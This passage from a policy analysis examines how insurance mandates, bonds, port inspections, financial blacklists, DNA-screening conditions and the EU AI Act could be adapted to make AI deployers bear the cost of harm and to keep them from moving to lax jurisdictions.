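Sharing the cost this widely gives each operator only a weak financial reason to be careful. If an accident cost $10.5 billion, private insurance would pay $500 million and the operators would share the other $10 billion. Each operator, including the one that caused the accident, would owe about $105 million per reactor. But the operator that caused it would also lose an expensive plant, and the operators have good reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their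 plants. The operators also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants, and it considers those ratings when it sets premiums.

The Act also caps what operators have to pay at about $15.5 billion. Victims would bear any cost above that unless Congress voted to compensate them. For very large accidents, the whole industry is therefore in much the same position as a judgment-proof firm.

Shipowners have insured one another for longer, through mutual associations called protection and indemnity clubs, which cover liability for oil spills, injuries and collisions. If a club's claims exceed its income, it can ask members for more money. Twelve clubs cover about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Each pays the first $10 million of any claim against its own members and shares any excess with the other clubs.

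The clubs also limit what members can gain by switching after a bad year. Suppose a shipowner pays $500,000 a year, has several accidents, and is quoted $800,000 to renew. Another club might want to offer $600,000, but under the clubs' agreement it generally can't charge less than $800,000 in the first year unless a committee finds the old club's quote unreasonable. A departing member must also settle what it may still owe for earlier years.

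Restricting price competition this way would often be illegal, and the European Commission has examined the agreement several times. In 1999 it exempted the clubs from competition law because sharing claims requires some common rules, and in 2012 it closed another investigation without finding a breach. The agreement binds only the clubs that sign it, and since 2022 many tankers carrying Russian oil have sailed with cover from little-known insurers outside the group.

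AI insurers could adopt a similar rule if competition authorities allowed it. They would need to cover most of the market and share claims records so that a firm could not hide its history from a new insurer. Customers would also have to reject insurance certificates from outside the group, as many ports do. The rule would not restrain a deployer willing to operate without insurance.

### Proof of money before starting work

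Governments can require firms that would otherwise go uninsured to show they can pay for damage before they are allowed to operate. Texas did this with oil and gas companies. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't pollute groundwater. Some small operators went out of business instead and left the state to pay for the plugging.

From 2002 Texas required every operator to provide a bond. Most bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the operator failed to clean up. Annual premiums were typically 1–2.5% of the bond's value, but an operator with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay more than 10–15%. A company with five wells could meet the requirement with a $25,000 bond, which would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. The insurer might also ask a risky operator for collateral.

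Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next. Operators had to provide a bond when they renewed their annual licences, and the renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for one. Boomhower could therefore compare otherwise similar firms that came under the rule at different times. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year, counting from March to February:

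| Firms by output | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth had annual revenues below about $27,000, and the largest fifth above about $1 million. Small size alone would be a poor reason to welcome a firm's departure, but *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), an earlier version of the research, also found that the firms that left had 42% more rule violations per well than those that stayed. Plugging costs were more than twice annual revenue for 22% of the firms that left, compared with about 10% of the rest.

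Pollution fell as well. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the requirement took full effect, and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of the state's environmental rules fell by about 23%. The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on which firms left, because it depends on comparing the years before and after the change. However, in an earlier version of the paper, Boomhower also found a sudden fall in well blowouts, which can spill oil over a wide area, and no similar fall in neighbouring Louisiana.

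Most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records. In the break-even rule, *m* was below 1, so a high displacement rate was beneficial. This happened because the oil stayed in Texas, where nobody could legally extract it without a bond. But an AI deployer that fails to get a bond can move its business to a place that doesn't require one.

The bonds have not prevented wells from being abandoned in the long run, largely because they were too small. An operator with 100 wells could cover them all with one $250,000 bond, or $2,500 per well. According to Environment Texas' *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), money from bankrupt companies' bonds covered less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging wells in 2015. Texas has more than 11,000 abandoned wells, according to Peltz's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells*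 (2026). Both sources come from environmental campaign groups, but official and academic studies of other bonds reached similar conclusions. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of 13 states, and GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, judged that 84% of the bonds it examined on federal land were likely too low.

Well-funded companies also drill wells and sell them as output falls, until the wells reach an owner who can't afford to plug them, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow, contaminating land and water*. In 2026 New Mexico responded by requiring $150,000 for each well at high risk of abandonment and restricting transfers to weak operators. An AI rule would need a similar restriction on transfers, or a large company could sell a dangerous product to a small one just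 before the claims arrived.

A bond deters careless firms best when its price depends on how careful they are. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, such as those at petrol stations, over 14 years. Many American states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, by the same researchers, points out that such government schemes rarely charge customers according to their risk. A station with old, rusting tanks could pay as little as one with new tanks.

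When one state closed its fund, station owners had to turn to private insurers, which rewarded them for closing or replacing tanks that were likely to leak. In a 2009 draft, Yin and colleagues estimate that leaks fell by more than 20%, which prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved over $400 million, or about $130,000 per leak prevented.

Fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure because an insurer can check a tank's age and material and has records of how often similar tanks have leaked. The cost of plugging a well is also fairly predictable. An insurer assessing an AI agent has fewer past losses to study, and the deployer may change the agent's model a few weeks later. Until insurers know which signs of danger to look for, a compulsory bond for AI deployers would mostly exclude those with little money, whether or not they were careful.

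### A jointly owned insurer for AI developers

Trout proposes a narrow mandate under which a few leading AI developers would preferably own a catastrophe insurer together. This resembles the nuclear scheme more than the Texas one. The law would also bar each developer from complying through its own captive insurer.

Trout favours a single insurer partly because competing insurers have reason to be lenient. If one insurer asks a client to install a safeguard costing $10 million a year and a rival offers the same cover without it, the client will be tempted to switch. An insurer that covered every leading developer could insist on the safeguard without losing business. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone because rivals would benefit too. Each developer would have a financial reason to worry about the others' mistakes, as nuclear operators do.

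The plan's greatest weakness is its small number of members. If five developers each promised to contribute up to $10 billion after an accident, they could raise $50 billion. That is more than three times what the nuclear industry could raise, but only 0.3% of the $16 trillion that Weil uses to illustrate a very large disaster. The developers might also be unable to pay. A nuclear operator can keep selling electricity after an accident at someone else's plant, but an AI disaster might frighten investors and customers away from every developer at once, especially if their models shared the same flaw. Setting the money aside in advance would solve that problem, but would cost the companies far more than a promise.

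A mandate for developers also would not directly affect most deployers. An insurer might persuade a developer to monitor its customers more closely, but that could make dangerous customers switch to an open-weight model from a company outside the scheme. Trout's proposal is therefore better suited to preventing catastrophes at the leading developers than to keeping risky deployers under oversight.

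### The cybersecurity objection

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer, because they expect AI insurers to judge clients' precautions no better than cyber insurers do. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that insurers often sent clients to lawyers after a cyberattack, and that the lawyers discouraged written reports in case a court ordered the client to hand them over. As a result, insurers lost information that could have helped them prevent later attacks.

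CSIS credits insurers with shaping corporate cybersecurity in practice while Congress debated the subject for decades. It also says the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' precautions. Both claims could be true, since an insurer can make every client adopt a password policy without knowing whether staff follow it.

Insurers can reduce accidents, as the fuel-tank study shows, but the example of cybersecurity suggests that they may not. The main difference seems to be how cheaply an insurer can tell a careful client from a careless one. AI currently looks closer to cybersecurity, though some AI products are easier to test than a company's whole computer network. An insurer can give an invoice-paying agent 10,000 invoices, including some forgeries, and count its mistakes, but it can't run a comparable test for a catastrophe that has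 never happened. This is a problem for Trout's proposal, which relies on insurers for the risks that are hardest to measure.

### Incident records, verifiers and a federal backstop

CSIS proposes several changes that would give insurers better information and more capacity. One is a national database of AI incidents at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its recommendations and the one the others depend on. The database would be modeled on aviation's safety reporting system, which lets pilots report mistakes in confidence. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

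AI firms would need similar protection, because a report of a failure could otherwise help a customer sue them. If a confidential database also recorded how many agents of each type were in use, insurers could learn how often each type goes wrong, which would reduce the unfamiliarity that makes AI hard to insure. The database would do much less about adverse selection, which depends on differences in risk between firms that look alike to insurers. An insurer still could not see that a particular applicant had reported 20 failures.

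Licensed verifiers could help with those differences. Under CSIS's plan, governments would license independent organisations to check AI firms against agreed standards, and insurers could then rely on their findings. But a firm that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

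AI verifiers would need similar independence. A regulator could assign verifiers to firms and repeat a sample of their tests. A licence alone would probably not be enough, since a verifier could keep it for years while competing for clients by asking few difficult questions.

For losses too large for private insurers, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop in stages, with several layers like the nuclear scheme. This could solve the problem of correlated losses, which audits can't fix. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms using one model, holding $1 billion against a shared fault added $50,000 a year to each firm's premium. If the government promised to pay everything above $200 million, private insurers would need to hold only a fifth as much, and the added premium would fall to $10,000 a year.

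A free backstop would also subsidise the risk. In the same example, the government would expect an $800 million bill once every 100 years, which averages $8 million a year, or $8,000 per firm. Firms that all relied on one model would no longer bear most of the cost of that choice, so they would have less reason to spread their business among several. Congress could charge insurers for the backstop in advance, and charge less to those whose clients use a variety of models. It could also recover the money from AI companies afterwards, as Price–Anderson does with nuclear operators, but a flat charge on every company would make careful ones pay for the others' mistakes.

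## Designs that limited escape to lax jurisdictions and providers

A compulsory bond or insurance policy binds only firms that operate where the law requires it. Shipowners and banks have long been able to operate from elsewhere, so regulators began checking them where they still had to do business, such as the port where a ship unloads or the country where a borrower lives. Other authorities have put pressure on lax countries directly or on the customers of lax suppliers.

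### Inspecting ships in port

Every merchant ship must register with a country, which is responsible for its safety. Owners can choose a country they have no other connection with. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run large open registries, which accept foreign owners and charge them little tax. An owner who dislikes one registry's rules can switch to another by filing paperwork.

In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports. The agreement, the Paris MoU, now has 27 active members, including Canada. Inspectors hold every ship to international safety and labour standards, even if the country where it is registered never signed them, and can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. Members share their inspection records, and a ship banned by one member can't call at the others' ports. Owners therefore gain little by looking for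 a lax port within the region.

According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors made 16,474 inspections that year and detained ships in 4.2% of them. The rate varied widely by flag:

| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Share ending in detention |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 35 | 34.3% |
| Tanzania | 85 | 28.2% |
| Comoros | 89 | 23.6% |
| Panama | 1,891 | 5.4% |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 4.7% |
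| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 3.3% |
| Norway | 548 | 1.8% |

The Paris MoU also publishes White, Grey and Black Lists of flags, based on three years of inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7% as acceptable and blacklists a flag only if its rate is higher than chance is likely to explain. Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections. A 7% rate would have produced about 10, and the limit for the Black List was 15. Ships with White List flags can qualify for less frequent inspections, which saves their owners time and gives registries a reason to turn bad ships away.

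From 2023 to 2025, the ten flags on the Black List accounted for about 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions. If detentions are a proxy for expected harm, the concentration ratio is about 4. In 2025, the three large open registries accounted for 35% of inspections and 38% of detentions, a ratio of 1.1. So the worst ships were concentrated in a few small registries, not in open registries generally.

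It is harder to show that inspections have made shipping safer. The Black List has shrunk from the 14 flags reported in Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*, but a flag can leave the list because its worst ships have moved to another registry. Detentions rose from 3.0% of inspections in 2019 to 4.2% in 2025, and the Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any one kind of defect. The Tokyo MoU, a similar agreement in Asia and the Pacific, credits its inspections with reducing accidents. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* supports this claim with a falling accident rate that is strongly correlated with the detention rate. But both rates would also have fallen if ships had improved for some other reason.

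Strict ports cannot inspect ships that never call at them, and such ships have become more common since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That December the EU banned most imports of Russian crude by sea, and the G7 countries let their companies carry and insure Russian oil for other buyers only if it sold below a price cap. Traders responded with a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers, which carry oil to countries such as India and China with insurance from outside the main shipowners' clubs. Estimates of the fleet's size range from several hundred tankers to more than a thousand, depending on the definition.

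These tankers often sail close to European coasts without stopping, so a spill could harm countries that never had a chance to inspect them. Some ships also fly the flags of countries that have not registered them, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. Ports can reliably constrain only owners who want to do business there. Similarly, European regulators could control which AI agents European companies buy, but not agents abroad that contact Europeans uninvited.

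### Applying another country's rules to your own banks

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors do. From 1998 to 2007, British regulators set each bank's minimum capital separately, between 8% and 23% of its risk-adjusted assets. These minimums applied to British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to branches of foreign banks, because those followed their home country's rules, which typically required a flat 8%.

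In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek measured how much lending moved to the exempt branches. When tighter minimums reduced regulated banks' lending growth by 1 percentage point, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3 points. But the average branch lent only £630 million, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. With 173 branches and 104 regulated banks, the branches replaced about a third of the lost lending (3 × (0.63/9.5) × (173/104)).

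Estimates by Aiyar and colleagues imply that if the minimum capital requirement rose from 10% to 11% for banks with £100 billion of loans, those banks would cut lending by about £7 billion, and British branches of foreign banks would replace £2.3 billion of it. That share, one-third, is probably too low, since borrowers could also turn to banks abroad or sell bonds. In preliminary work, Aiyar and colleagues also found that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, where they could escape the rule and keep the customer.

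Basel III, the international banking rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, bases one capital requirement on where the borrower is, so a foreign bank can't avoid it by lending through a branch. During a lending boom, a country can require extra capital against loans to its own companies and households. Regulators in other countries must then apply the same requirement, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' loans there. For example, if a bank makes a fifth of its loans in a country that requires an extra 2%, and the rest in countries that require nothing extra, it must hold an extra 0.4% overall.

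Aiyar and colleagues expected this reciprocity to eliminate the leakage through branches, but their data end before it began. Reciprocity doesn't apply to requirements that a regulator sets for one bank at a time, like those they studied. It also doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks, such as the private equity firms that took over much of America's leveraged lending.

A version for AI would have American regulators enforce British rules on American model providers when they serve British customers. Bank regulators have a reason to cooperate this way, because each may want the others' help during its own country's next boom. The United States would have less reason to do so for AI, because few other countries have AI providers whose behaviour abroad it would want them to police in return.

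### Naming countries with weak rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), created by the G7 countries, sets standards against money laundering and evaluates how well countries meet them. Its black list names countries that don't cooperate. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), the countries on it have committed to fix their weaknesses within an agreed time. Foreign banks may ask more questions about payments involving a grey-listed country or stop dealing with its banks, though grey-listing doesn't prohibit any transaction.

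*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Only 40–70% of this reduction reverses when the country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

Economists disagree about whether listing has a large effect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in inflows. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated earlier work on bank flows with more complete data and no longer found an effect. They found none on portfolio investment either. Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that many studies miss the effect because annual data hide a sudden reaction and banks may start to withdraw while the FATF is still evaluating a country.

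Fear of being grey-listed could change governments' behaviour even if the actual cost is small. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that businesses and civil society groups have used the threat of economic damage to press governments to comply. In October 2025, FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa from the grey list after they completed the reforms in their action plans (FATF, 2025).

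However, a country can pass the required laws without reducing crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that they did not measure money laundering. Launderers can also move to unlisted countries. Listing also hurts honest businesses in the listed country, since foreign banks may treat all its payments with suspicion. Inflows fell most in developing economies and countries more open to trade, so listing would probably put less pressure on a large, rich country.

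### Conditions on buyers

Companies sell synthetic DNA to laboratories around the world. Some sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so careful suppliers screen both the order and the customer. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 the government made screening a condition of research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that policy.

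The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, institutions with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

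An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their staff buy.

Suppose a supplier sells $10 million of DNA a year at a 20% profit, and screening would cost it $500,000. If not screening would lose it its federally funded customers, screening is worth the cost when those customers account for more than a quarter of its sales. A supplier that sells only to private customers saves $500,000 by not screening, and can undercut rivals that do. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and major American DNA companies want Congress to require every supplier to screen. Bills in both chambers could do this, but neither has become law.

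Nobody has yet measured how much the condition changes suppliers' behaviour. Under the 2024 policy, Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* cited the duties of federally funded buyers when declaring that the company complied. That suggests suppliers noticed the rule, but a company's own declaration doesn't prove that it screens well. Under the new policy NIST will test suppliers, but experts quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, doubt that it will have enough money and time, and point out that the policy does not apply in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep American customers.

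The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and wants it to be hard for a malicious buyer to find out which suppliers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The Paris MoU and the FATF instead publish the names of weak registries and countries. Naming a lax venue puts pressure on it if it has honest customers to lose, but also helps anyone looking for weak checks find it.

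A similar rule for AI could require publicly funded hospitals to buy only from model providers that verify all their business customers. It would also affect deployers that receive no public money but use the same providers.

### Shared blacklists

A merchant that one card-payment company drops could apply to another, so the industry keeps shared lists of dropped merchants. The best-known is Mastercard's MATCH. When a payment company closes a merchant's account for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed charges, it must add the merchant and its owners to the list. Other companies must check the list before accepting a new merchant. They may still accept a listed merchant, but many won't. Entries last five years.

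The list names owners, so a merchant can't escape it just by setting up a new company. Some merchants get around it by using another person's name or taking payment by other means, such as cryptocurrency.

The earlier example of 20 high-risk and 80 ordinary firms applying to cloud hosts shows what such a list could achieve and what it could cost. With five hosts and the same tests as before, the results are:

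| | High-risk firms that get in somewhere | Ordinary firms that get in somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Each host tests independently | 13 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| All hosts refuse any firm that one has rejected, after a single test | 4 of 20 | 72 of 80 |

The shared list keeps out nine more high-risk firms, but it also turns eight mistakes, each of which would have led to only one rejected application, into bans from every host. A mistaken entry in MATCH can shut out a small shop in the same way. Mastercard doesn't verify the entries, and the shop usually has to persuade the company that listed it to correct the error.

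An independent appeal would help ordinary firms that were wrongly listed. If reviewers readmitted seven of the eight listed ordinary firms and mistakenly readmitted two of the 16 listed high-risk firms, 79 ordinary firms and 6 high-risk firms would have a host. That is still less than half the number of high-risk firms that find a host when the hosts test independently.

### The reach of the EU's AI Act

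Like port inspection, the AI Act applies to foreign companies if they sell in the EU or people there use their systems' output. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU for the authorities to deal with. Importers and distributors must check that a high-risk system has the required documents and CE mark before they sell it.

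Authorities can enforce these duties most easily when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a medical scanner, because they can stop the product at the border. Most AI arrives over the internet. A large company with European customers and offices has a lot to lose by ignoring the Act, but a small provider abroad may have nothing in Europe to seize, as Clearview argued when the Dutch authority fined it. Regulators would then need help from companies that do business in Europe, such as app stores, payment companies and cloud hosts.

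### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries for how well they regulate civilian AI. Participating countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI had played a part in making them. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. A government would then lose trade if it offered AI companies lighter rules.

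The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell from a shoe whether an AI system helped design it, the way a port inspector can see a broken fire door. Exporters could provide certificates for their supply chains, but dishonest ones would have a strong incentive to lie. Chip exports are easier to control because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Even so, Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they couldn't buy.

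The FATF's experience suggests that certification would put the most pressure on small economies that depend on trade, which could discourage them from becoming havens for reckless deployers. Certification would have much less influence on the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are based, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, but think that differences between governments will make wider agreement difficult.

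### Common checks at cloud hosts

If cloud hosts agreed on the same know-your-customer checks and shared the names of customers they had banned, a customer refused by one host would find it harder to move to another. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer, which American lawyers call a group boycott, may break competition law. The concern is reasonable here because Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell AI services as well as computing power, and could use a common safety rule to exclude a start-up that competes with them.

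Governments could avoid much of this problem by requiring every host to make the same checks, so hosts would not need to agree among themselves. They could also let hosts share limited information. A 2015 American law, for example, protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats. Hosts could share confirmed facts, such as a customer's use of stolen payment cards, and each could decide whether to accept the customer. This would protect competition better than a common ban, but a lax host could ignore the information.

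### Where AI has something like a port

A port is a strong choke point because a ship has to go there to unload, and officials can examine it and stop it from leaving. The AI designs offer weaker versions:

| Design | What the deployer needs | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lawful access to European customers | Criminals, and foreign firms with little to lose in Europe |
| Certification of countries | Advanced chips or access to export markets | Deployers that need few chips and sell only at home or online |
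| Common checks at cloud hosts | Computing power from a participating host | Anyone who uses another host or their own computers |

For companies that train the largest models, advanced chips are the closest equivalent to the ports where governments inspect ships, because data centres with thousands of chips are hard to hide. Deployers of finished open-weight models don't need such a data centre.

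The firmest limit on smaller deployers may come from rules unrelated to AI, such as those on access to bank accounts. The fifteen-person firm from the first section needs access to its customers' accounts. EU law generally allows only authorised companies to connect to those accounts on a customer's behalf, so the firm would need authorisation or an authorised partner even if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers outside Europe. A fraudster who tricks people into making payments doesn't need that authorisation, but banks already have to check who opens the account that receives the money.
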